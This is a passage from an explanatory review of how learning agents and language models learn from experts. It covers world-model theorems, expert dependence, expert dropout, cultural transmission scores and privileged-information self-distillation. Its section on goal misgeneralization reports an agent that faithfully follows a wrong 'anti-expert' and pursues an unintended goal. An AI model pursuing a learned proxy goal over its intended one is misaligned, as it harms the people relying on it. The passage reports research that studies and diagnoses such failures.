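A neural network makes a prediction even for a move that the novice has never seen, where a table can leave the entry blank. Price and Boutilier's confidence check handles this by tracking how much evidence there is, while Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues add failures and recoveries to the data. Their comparison doesn't show that bad dynamics predictions alone caused the collapse, because the reward and value predictions were also trained on the narrower data.

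### Does competence require a world model?

It might seem that a novice that performs well without the expert must have learned how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to achieve either of two such sequences. A goal has depth n if it involves at most n steps, each of which may take many actions. The proof assumes that, for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

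Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 at a goal depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

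In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time. The agent has to try it 100 times, and can aim either for at most r openings or for more than r. A good agent aims for more than r when r is 50 and for at most r when r is 90. Its choice switches when r is near 70, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues show how to detect the switch from the agent's actions.

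The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to less general agents. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

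The requirement of many goals seriously restricts how the result applies to the novices discussed here. The copying novice at the junction always gets the 10, but it has only one goal and no map. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that concern only the next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A good score on the expert's task is therefore weak evidence of a world model, and a better test would give the novice new goals that take several steps.

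The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, so an agent could miss the event entirely. The theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged world. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result to conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which.

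A more basic objection is that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a huge table would satisfy the theorem without planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. For predicting what a novice will do after the expert leaves, whether the novice plans with a world model matters as much as what information its policy contains.

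### Knowledge that a policy doesn't use

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOKE* a large gap between what a language model could predict and what it did. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text game, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The model first imitated 16,247 steps from successful demonstrations and then completed 60.4% of games in unfamiliar homes.

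The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict an action's result from the model's internal state just before it, such as whether an object would be clean or in the player's hand. In cases where the same command had different results, the probes were right about 98% to 100% of the time, while probes that saw only the command did no better than chance. Probes on the original model, before any training on the game, did equally well, so the information they read came from the model's general training and not from the demonstrations.

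Their method, EVOKE, tries to make the policy use this knowledge. It poses different goals in a situation that the policy has reached. At a shop's checkout page, for example, a buyer who is ready should place the order, but one who wants to change the selection should go back to the cart. The researchers carry out the candidate actions, a larger language model judges which ones helped with each goal, and the policy learns to rank those above the others. After two rounds, with 1,482 labelled decisions, success in unfamiliar homes rose to 91.8%.

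Much of that gain did not depend on the alternative goals. Training on the original goals alone, with the same ranking method and number of updates, raised success to 85.9%. Like DAgger, this version learned from situations the policy itself had reached, which may explain much of its improvement.

The alternative goals made a much bigger difference in a direct test of whether the policy took account of its goal. Guo and colleagues built 812 pairs of decisions that differed only in the goal, with no action right for both. The imitating policy got both decisions right in 19.5% of pairs, and training on the original goals raised this only to about 24%. Imitating correct actions for the alternative goals gave about 44%, and EVOKE about 47%. Those two policies had an advantage because the test resembles their training. Even so, EVOKE got at least one decision wrong in more than half the pairs,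 although the probes could predict the actions' consequences almost perfectly.

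## Learning the task or learning to follow the expert

Most of the novices so far had a built-in rule for using the expert, such as a bonus for the expert's moves or a loss for departing from them. A reinforcement learner can also learn to use an expert without such a rule. If it is rewarded for reaching a hidden goal and can see an expert heading there, it can earn the reward by following the expert. The novice then has little incentive to learn the way, and it may be unable to find the goal when the expert leaves.

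Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, trained novices like this in simulated buildings of two or more rooms. In each episode the goal was in a corner of one of the rooms, and the expert knew which corner. The novice got a reward only for reaching the goal, not for staying near the expert. It did equally well with or without an expert when it could see the whole building and the goal. The expert helped when the novice couldn't see the goal, because otherwise the novice had to search the corners one after another.

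Borsa and colleagues point out that seeing an expert can't lower the best score a novice can achieve, because the novice is free to ignore it. This is only true while the expert is there. The trained novices looked for the expert, got close to it and followed it to the goal, even in a larger building with nine rooms. Without the expert, a novice went to any goal it could see and otherwise waited in the room where it had started. It had been through the building before, but had never needed to learn the layout. These novices learned to follow from reward alone, but they were just as dependent on the expert as the model-free novice in the simulations by Keßler and colleagues, which followed because of a fixed rule.

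To break this dependence, the researchers hid the expert at random, with a probability of 0.25 at first, then 0.5, 0.75 and finally 1. They raised the probability every 250,000 steps, a quarter of the normal training period. By the end, the novice could find the goals alone. The novice practiced alone throughout the last stage, so it is hard to know how much of this skill came from the expert.

### Why watching an expert may teach nothing

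A novice can only become dependent if it learns to use the expert in the first place, and ordinary model-free learners often don't. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with the example of a locked door. The only reward is at a goal behind the door. The novice sees an expert open the door with a key, but the door closes again and the novice gets no reward in that episode. A policy-gradient learner, a common type of model-free learner, adjusts its policy in the direction

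Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × R_t

Here ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the adjustment that would make the action at step t more probable, and R_t is the discounted total of the rewards that followed. In an episode without reward, every R_t is zero, so the sum is zero and the novice's policy doesn't change, even though the novice has seen how to open the door.

Q-learning has a similar problem. After enough practice without reward, all the values are close to zero, so the new estimate for the moment when the door opens is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, the same as for any other moment.

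Price and Boutilier's novice didn't have this difficulty, because it recorded the expert's moves in a world model whether or not a reward followed. Ndousse and colleagues gave a model-free network a similar advantage by adding layers that predict what the novice will see next, given what it sees now and its own action. Training reduces the average error of these predictions:

(1/T) × Σ_t |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

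Here ŝ_{t+1} is the prediction and s_{t+1} is what the novice sees. If the network fails to predict that a door will open, the error is large, and reducing it changes the layers that the predictor shares with the policy. To predict the next view accurately, the network also has to predict where the expert will go. The predictions only improve the information the policy uses. The network doesn't plan with them, and it gets no reward for copying the expert.

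The researchers tested this in Goal Cycle, a 13-by-13 board with three identical goal tiles that the novice must visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The novice earns 1 point for the first tile and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. Choosing randomly between the other two tiles loses 0.25 points on average, so guessing is worthwhile only for a novice that can use the result to work out the order, which a beginner can't do yet.

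All the solo learners settled on visiting one tile and stopping, as did all the novices trained beside experts without an additional loss. With the prediction loss, most of the novices trained beside experts ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. A loss for reproducing the current view instead of predicting the next one also helped novices learn from the experts, but less. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed that expert. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, the novices had no incentive to rely on the experts and learned to solve the task much as the experts did.

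### Mixing solo and accompanied episodes

Ndousse and colleagues followed one of the successful novices through training and regularly tested it alone. At first it could solve the task without the experts. After about 500,000 episodes, its solo score began to fall, although its score with the experts present was still rising. It had stopped exploring when alone. A novice can evidently lose a skill it already has if following is safer and the expert is always there.

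The researchers then trained the same novice differently from about that point, with 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with an expert. It could still solve the task alone and still used experts when they were present. It scored higher alone than learners that had only ever trained alone.

This was a single run, and the change came about when the dependence was setting in, so it shows that mixed training can prevent dependence, but not that it can reverse it in a novice that has long depended on experts. The solo baseline was also weak, since those learners never got past the first tile. The experts had learned the task alone, starting with a small penalty that the researchers gradually increased. Solo learners trained the same way might have done as well as the novice.

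### Hiding the expert within an episode

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed an agent that watches an expert for part of an episode and then continues alone. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with several coloured spheres. It receives a reward of 1 for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses 1 for each wrong one. The order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, so with five spheres a randomly chosen order is correct one time in twelve. The landscape and the order change between episodes. The expert is a scripted program that knows the order.

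The agent has a recurrent memory, meaning some of the network's internal activity carries over from one step to the next. An additional training loss makes the network predict where the expert is relative to the agent. The researchers also use *expert dropout*, in which the expert disappears and reappears during the episode, switching with probability p at each step. If p were 0.01, each period with or without the expert would last 100 steps on average. While the expert is hidden, the agent can keep earning rewards only if it remembers the order or works it out for itself.

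The network's weights stop changing after training, so anything the agent keeps from a new demonstration must be in its recurrent memory. That information is useless in the next episode, which has a different order. The ability to learn an order from an expert lasts across episodes because it is stored in the weights.

### The cultural transmission score

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure this ability with a score, CT:

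CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score in an episode. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo is its score without the expert. The researchers use tasks that the agent did not encounter in training, so it can't succeed by remembering old routes.

The table shows the score for five imaginary agents, with their results as fractions of E. The first three rows correspond to the researchers' reference values of 0, 0.75 and 1.

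| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task without the expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fails with or without the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.75 can therefore come from an agent that remembers nothing or from one that remembers quite a lot. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), acknowledges this weakness. A score of 0 is even more ambiguous, so readers need to interpret CT together with the agent's total score.

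A_solo comes from the same trained agent, so it also differs from the scores of the solo baselines used so far. CT measures only how much the agent gains from the expert in the current episode. An agent that learned a lot from experts and then outgrew them would therefore get a CT near 0.

### From following to independence

In a simple version of the task, with four spheres on flat, empty ground, the agent went through four phases of training:

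1. It learned to move around and explored, with little improvement in its score.
2. It learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the order while the expert was hidden, and CT approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself, and CT fell back towards 0 while its total score kept rising.

In the last phase the agent tried out different orders, worked out the correct one and then repeated it more efficiently than the expert, which passed through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. The agent can't have copied its method of experimenting from the expert, because the expert always knew the order. But the agent seems to have needed experts to get that far, since a learner trained without one ended up avoiding the spheres altogether and scored nothing. The agent's clear advantage over this solo baseline remained after it no longer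 needed the expert.

For their main agent, the researchers prevented this last phase. They gradually widened the range of training tasks, adding larger worlds, bumpier ground and more obstacles whenever CT was high enough. This kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85. The resulting agent can learn from an expert in many different worlds, but it needs a demonstration in each new episode to solve the task.

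### What the agent remembers

Expert dropout taught the agent to remember the demonstration rather than only follow the expert. An agent that trained with the expert always visible learned faster, but it had no memory of the demonstration to use when the expert disappeared.

The researchers tested memory over ten consecutive periods of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The main agent continued to do well for several periods after the expert left, although each of its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. The agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert left, but it had also trained without the widening range of tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. A separate experiment with five spheres does isolate it, and the agent trained with dropout again had the higher CT.

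Both directions around the cycle are equally good, so the direction the agent chose shows whether it was using the demonstration. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. It could also learn from recordings of a human player, though they all came from one member of the research team. With six spheres and a route that crossed itself many times, the agent could follow the expert perfectly but couldn't remember the whole route.

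Bhoopchand and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had memorised a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, because both produce the same behaviour as long as nothing moves. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears but keeping their order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would then go to the old positions, much as the copying novice at the junction kept turning left after the rewards had swapped. An agent that had memorised the order could still complete the cycle.

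### Following an expert that is wrong

During training, every expert had visited the spheres in the correct order. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same agent with an *anti-expert*, which visits them in a wrong order and never disappears. The agent followed it, repeatedly losing points, and scored far below a policy that acts at random. The network receives its past rewards as an input, so its input included evidence that the order was wrong.

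The agent also kept repeating an incorrect route after the expert that demonstrated it had disappeared. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes another case in which the expert switched from the correct route to a wrong one halfway through. The agent followed the switch, even though it had already seen the correct order.

Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for this kind of failure, in which a learner keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the reward during training was correct. In training, an agent that aimed to visit the spheres in the right order would have behaved much like one that aimed to follow the expert, so the rewards did little to favor one goal over the other. Researchers could tell which goal the agent had learned only by pairing it with an expert that was wrong.

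For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck in one place, which they count as a loss of ability rather than pursuit of the wrong goal. This is fairly harmless, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1. The agent with the anti-expert did much worse because it could still cross difficult ground and keep up with its partner.

"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. It does require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little extra training. The agent may not have met this condition, because it had never found the order without an expert. But a lack of ability can't fully explain the result, since the agent could have avoided the penalties by keeping away from the spheres.

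The agent behaves as if its goal were to be where the expert goes, so it would follow an expert that had any goal or none. This error differs from the ones in inverse reinforcement learning, where a novice may wrongly infer what the expert wants or adopt a goal that doesn't suit the novice.

Random mistakes by the expert did less damage than consistent ones. The agent could still identify and remember the correct order when up to about 30% of the expert's movement was random, although it had never trained with such an expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with more varied experts, including unreliable ones and some with different goals, so that the agent learns when to follow and when to explore. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training solved a similar problem in a video game. An agent trained with a coin always at the far end of the level ran to the end and ignored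 the coin when it was elsewhere. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect it anywhere.

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) examines how a learner can choose whom to learn from while repeatedly picking among options with unknown payoffs. It points out that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another, and argues for methods that can identify and use partial expertise.

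### Learning from earlier generations

An expert can also be too good for the novice's long-term benefit. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from one another over several generations. They first trained agents beside an expert that had access to the solution but made errors at an adjustable rate. In each episode, the agent attempted the same task several times, and the expert was visible less often with each attempt. With four attempts, the agent could see the expert 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of the time.

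After this training, the researchers fixed the weights and replaced the expert with agents from the previous generation. In one task, the agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits by guessing one digit at a time. Successive generations improved until they outperformed the unreliable experts from training, but they improved less if those experts had been too accurate. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied too much on social learning and so learned less about finding the answer independently. Experts that were too random didn't work well either, because the agents never learned to use them.

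In a navigation task, agents did best with more accurate, though still imperfect, experts. The researchers suggest that learning from others was harder in this task because the agent first had to find the expert and follow it. Scores in each generation usually dropped slightly on the last attempt or two, when the agent could rarely or never see its predecessor. The agents remembered most of what they had learned but still depended somewhat on demonstrations.

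The researchers compared these agents with learners that had the same amount of time on the new task but no predecessor to watch. The comparison somewhat favors the generations, because their initial training included an expert with access to the solution.

A second set of experiments did not use that expert. Each generation started with a new, untrained network and trained in the presence of the previous generation. The previous generation gradually disappeared from view throughout training, so by the end each learner had to do the task alone. On the digit task, the second generation already outperformed a single learner that had trained for as long as five generations combined.

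Some of this advantage probably came from starting afresh. Networks that train for a long time can settle on a poor strategy early and fail to improve on it. Resetting the last layers of a single network during training also helped. Combining resets with learning from earlier generations worked better than either method alone, so learning from earlier generations seems to have had a benefit beyond that of a fresh start.

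### An expert that made no measurable difference

Methods that worked on small boards may not be enough in a more complicated world. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) introduced Multi-Agent Craftax, a multiplayer version of the survival game Crafter, in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*. They trained new agents alongside experts that had already learned the game. Some new agents could see the experts throughout, some only for the first 50 steps of each episode, and some not at all. The experts still took part in the game when they were invisible, so every new agent could benefit from the tools they left behind.

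Agents that never saw the experts completed an average of 15.44 of the 22 achievements. Agents that could always see them averaged 14.44, or 15.44 when also trained with a loss for predicting what the other players would do. The CT score was −0.056 without this loss and −0.010 with it, both with a margin of error of about 0.08, so neither result shows any benefit from the experts.

However, the experts completed only 15.84 achievements, so there was little left to learn from them. If agents in both visible conditions had matched the experts exactly, CT would have been (15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84, or about 0.025, which is well within the margin of error. The test would have been stronger with better experts, or with a comparison earlier in training, when the solo agents were still weak.

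Another reason for the result, Ye and colleagues suggest, is that the agents rarely stayed close enough to learn from each other. When the researchers rewarded the agents for staying close, they did so but completed fewer achievements. Following another player takes time away from exploring and gathering resources, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can learn quickly from what it sees.

When four agents learned the game together without experts, they did reach some of the harder achievements more often than an agent playing alone. More than 90% of the time that an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it, which saved the user from collecting wood and building its own. The agents didn't have to learn anything from each other to get this benefit, and an agent would lose it immediately if moved to an empty world.

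## When the expert knows something the novice cannot see

The scripted experts that knew the right order of the spheres showed it as they moved, so a novice could learn it by watching. An expert can also act on information that the novice never gets. A driving program in a simulator may have the exact position of every car, and a tutor may have the answer sheet. Researchers call information *privileged* if it is available during training but not to the novice at test time.

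Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a theory of learning with privileged information in 2009. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-teaching methods for language models, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that this information had a modest role in the original theory. It helped the learner identify difficult training examples, but the learner's final decisions never used it. Copying an expert is riskier, because the expert's actions may depend directly on what the novice can't see.

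### Imitation averages the expert's actions

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the right door earns 10 and opening the wrong one loses 10. Anyone can give up 1 to look through a window first and see where the prize is. The expert already knows, so it always goes straight to the right door.

The novice sees the same two closed doors every time. The expert goes left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, so behaviour cloning gives each door a probability of 50%. This novice earns 0 on average, the same as it would earn by doing nothing. A solo baseline that learned from reward could discover the window and earn 9.

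In general, let h be everything the novice can see, u the hidden information, and q_u(a | h) the probability that an expert who knows u takes action a. The average of the expert's policies, given what the novice can see, is

q̄(a | h) = Σ_u P(u | h) × q_u(a | h)

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that this average is the best the novice can do when it trains to minimise the divergence KL(q_u ‖ π), as behaviour cloning does. For any policy π that depends only on h,

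E[KL(q_u ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_u ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)]

This follows from writing log(q_u / π) as log(q_u / q̄) + log(q̄ / π). The second logarithm doesn't depend on u, so averaging over u replaces its weights q_u with q̄. The first term on the right is the same for every novice. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when π equals q̄.

At the doors, training can't reduce the novice's loss below log 2, or about 0.69, which is its loss when it opens each door half the time. If the novice looked through the window half the time and opened each door a quarter of the time, its loss at the first step would be log 4, or about 1.39. Training therefore pushes the novice away from the window, although looking would earn more reward. More recordings don't help, and neither does DAgger, because an expert asked what to do at the start would still name a door.

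Reversing the order of the divergence makes little difference. The novice then learns a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. If the expert gave 98% to the right door and 1% each to the wrong door and the window, the novice would look about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

### Three cases from robotics

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language-model researchers did, and Robert and Qader draw on three of their results. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen and colleagues trained a driving program that received the exact layout of the scene, then trained a second program to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained most of the information the first program had been given. If what the novice sees (h) nearly determines what only the expert is given (u), the average policy is almost the same as the expert's.

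Weihs and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite case, in which the novice cannot observe the information the expert acts on. They showed that imitation then averages over that information and can produce provably poor policies, and they called the resulting loss the *imitation gap*. The cloned novice at the doors has an imitation gap of 10, since the expert earns 10 and the novice earns nothing.

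In *rapid motor adaptation*, a method for legged robots that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the novice learns to infer the privileged information from its own recent history. For example, a robot that cannot sense how slippery the ground is could estimate it from its last few steps. This works only if the robot's ordinary behaviour produces the evidence. A novice at the doors would not know where the prize was until it looked through the window, even if it remembered everything it had seen.

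### A language model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation usually needs a larger model to mark the student's writing. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replaced the larger model with a copy of the student that can see a worked solution. In this method, *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is no more capable than the student was at the start, only better informed. For each mathematical problem, training goes through four steps:

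1. The student receives the problem x and writes an answer ŷ of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, a reference solution y*, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing, but reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position.
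4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) × Σ_n Σ_v min{ p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)], τ }

Here v runs over the vocabulary. The teacher's probability p_T(v) depends on x, y* and the student's first n − 1 tokens, while the student's probability p_S(v) depends only on x and those tokens. Without the cap τ, the inner sum would be the divergence KL(p_T ‖ p_S). Zhao and colleagues added the cap because the teacher and student differed most on style, such as connecting words, and those differences would otherwise have outweighed the differences on mathematics.

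In one example, the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher is also given the derivative, 6x + 2, and the answer, 14. If the student has written "6x", the teacher can assign a probability of almost 1 to "+ 2" coming next, and the loss raises the student's probability of writing it.

In mathematics, unlike with the two doors, the solution follows from the problem, so in principle nothing is hidden from a student with unlimited computation. But a real student has to choose each token before it has worked out the rest of the solution. If it can't yet tell which of several approaches the problem needs, it may learn an average over problems that look alike to it, much as the novice did at the doors.

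### Training the informed and uninformed policies together

A frozen teacher can use a hint only as well as the original model could. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that smaller models often use hints badly until they have practised. Their method, π-Distill, which appeared in February 2026, therefore trains the teacher as well. One network plays both parts, acting as the teacher π_T when it sees a hint and as the student π_S when it doesn't. Training maximises

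J = α × J_T + (1 − α) × J_S

with

J_T = E[R] − β × KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

J_S = E[(π_S / π_T) × R] − β × KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

R is the reward for a run, and both averages are over runs that the teacher produces. J_T trains the teacher to earn reward without straying too far from what the student would do. J_S trains the student on the same runs, and the ratio π_S / π_T gives more weight to runs that the student might have produced. α sets how much each objective counts. Even at α = 1, when only the teacher's objective counts, the student can improve because it shares the teacher's weights.

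The penalty can make an informed teacher take steps it doesn't need. Suppose a student at the two doors already looks through the window 90% of the time, always opens the right door afterwards, and otherwise picks a door at random. A teacher that goes straight to the prize earns 10 minus a penalty of β × log(1/0.05), or about 3β. A teacher that looks first earns 9 minus a penalty of only about 0.1β. Once β exceeds about 0.35, the teacher does better by looking, even though it already knows where the prize is, and its runs then demonstrate something the student can use. But this only works if the student already tends to look. If the student chose evenly among the two doors and the window, every choice would carry the same penalty and the teacher would go straight to the prize.

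Penaloza and colleagues developed π-Distill because companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, so others can record what these models do but not why. The researchers recorded successful runs on customer-service and travel-planning tasks and made three kinds of hint from them: the actions with all their details, the names of the actions alone, and a summary written by the model in training. The students then worked on new tasks without hints. π-Distill outperformed the usual approach of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when the imitation stage had access to the stronger model's full reasoning.

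They also tested a version of self-distillation in which the student produces the runs and maximises E[R] − β × KL(π_S ‖ π_T). It beat the usual combination only in some cases. Unlike the method of Zhao and colleagues, it also rewards the student for succeeding in its own runs, so a student could in principle learn that looking through the window helps even if the teacher never does it. π-Distill trains only on the teacher's runs, so its student cannot learn this if the teacher never looks.

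### Gains in mathematics, with and without the solution

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of language models, and tested them on three sets of competition problems without showing them the solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The reinforcement learner received a reward only for a correct final answer.

| Model size | Before training | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best checkpoint | Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint |
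|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 64.0 |

Only the smallest model improved by much. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards inflates both methods' scores, and they differ little on the larger models. Self-distillation needed far less text, since it used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight of up to 16,000 each.

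Besides the solution, the teacher had another advantage that may explain some of these gains. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering (thinking mode on) or answer directly (thinking mode off). In this study, the student wrote its training answers with thinking mode off, while the teacher read them with it on.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, repeated this arrangement, then withheld the solution from the teacher. The average score across the same three model sizes, with thinking mode on, rose from 53.5 to 56.2 when the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4 when it saw only the problem. When teacher and student both had thinking mode on, training with the solution lowered the average to 50.7.

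Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested students that answered with thinking mode off. Students whose teacher had seen only the problem outscored those whose teacher had also seen the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

The solution helped the teacher solve problems. On those that the original model had failed twelve times in a row, the teacher succeeded at most 3% of the time without the solution and 41% to 64% of the time with it. The solution also made it much better at finishing an answer in which the student had already made a mistake. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher such unfinished answers and asked whether they were correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even when it had the solution. It could reach the right result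 by following the solution without finding the student's mistake.

Training uses the teacher's token probabilities, not its stated verdicts, so the researchers also checked whether those probabilities separated good answers from bad ones, and found that they did not do so reliably. After the teacher was removed, the learner seems to have kept mostly the style of reasoning that thinking mode produces, which the teacher could pass on without any privileged information.

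### Hesitation that the student still needs

The method can harm models that already reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models with full solutions, and all five got worse on competition mathematics. The largest drop was from 37.2% correct to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%. Training on a number puzzle gave mixed results, and one reasoning model improved slightly.

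To test whether the solution was responsible, the researchers gave the 1.7-billion-parameter student a larger teacher. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when this teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The student's training answers had the same length limit in both cases, so short training answers alone can't explain the drop.

The damage also depended on how long the student could think in the test. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did as well or worse, and their answers were much shorter. The teacher also writes short answers, which works well because it can see the solution. The student learned to write short answers without having the solution.

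Kaur and colleagues looked for an explanation in words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders. They scored the same student answers with an informed and an uninformed teacher. The uninformed teacher tended to support these words, while the informed one tended to penalise them, even in a correct answer, where it gave one "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed larger teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per thousand tokens, compared with 3.85 before training and 3.79 after training with the uninformed one.

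An expert at the two doors doesn't need the window, and a teacher with the solution has little need for a second look, so training discourages steps that only the novice needs. The researchers also counted the positions where the teacher gave every token a probability below 25%, leaving several continuations open. For one reasoning model, seeing the full solution cut the median share of such positions from about 8.3% to 3.5%. It made almost no difference for a model trained to answer without long deliberation, which may be why self-distillation harms such models less.

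Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that the lost hesitation causes the lower scores. A model that writes "wait" less often might be missing a useful check, or both changes might come from something else that the training altered. A more direct test would be to exempt these words from the loss and see whether the student's accuracy recovers.

### What kind of hint to give

If complete solutions make a teacher overconfident, partial hints might work better. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of hint while distilling an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table gives the student's scores on two broad sets of test questions, which it answered without hints. Before training, the student scored 60.4 and 35.4.

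| Hint during training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with the working carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Steps without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

The final answer was worse than no hint, and the full working added almost nothing. A list of steps without the working helped most. The list shows what to do next but leaves the calculation to the model, so it is closer to a skill that the student could use on another problem.

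These scores come from a method designed to keep hints from misleading the student. During training, Yu and colleagues show the hint to both the teacher and a copy of the student. If the two still disagree about a token, the hint can't be the reason, so the difference probably reflects the teacher's greater ability. The student learns most strongly from tokens where the two disagree and the teacher gives the higher probability. In ordinary distillation, showing a similar hint only to the teacher helped a little at first, but performance later declined.

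In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, students stayed closer to their original performance when their teacher had seen only the final answer than when it had seen a full solution. The study differs from that of Yu and colleagues in too many ways to say why the final answer did less harm. Yu and colleagues used a larger teacher and models with thinking mode off, while Kaur and colleagues used self-distillation in reasoning models.

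Robert and Qader describe another approach, by Kara and Ersoy, in which a separate model copies the correct steps of the student's answer and rewrites only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher saw this corrected answer scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, even where the student had made no mistake, while the corrected answer changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong.

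### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

A teacher can succeed every time and still leave the student unchanged. Feng and colleagues prove this with a task in which the student writes T digits, each 0 or 1, and succeeds if they are all the same. At first, the student chooses each digit by a fair coin toss. Two of the 2ᵀ possible strings are correct, so its chance of success is 2/2ᵀ = 2¹⁻ᵀ, or 1 in 512 for ten digits.

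The teacher sees the student's complete answer before marking it, and recommends the last digit of that answer at every position. If the student wrote 0110100101, the teacher recommends 1 throughout. If the teacher wrote its own answer by this rule, it would produce ten 1s in this case, and it would succeed whatever the student had written.

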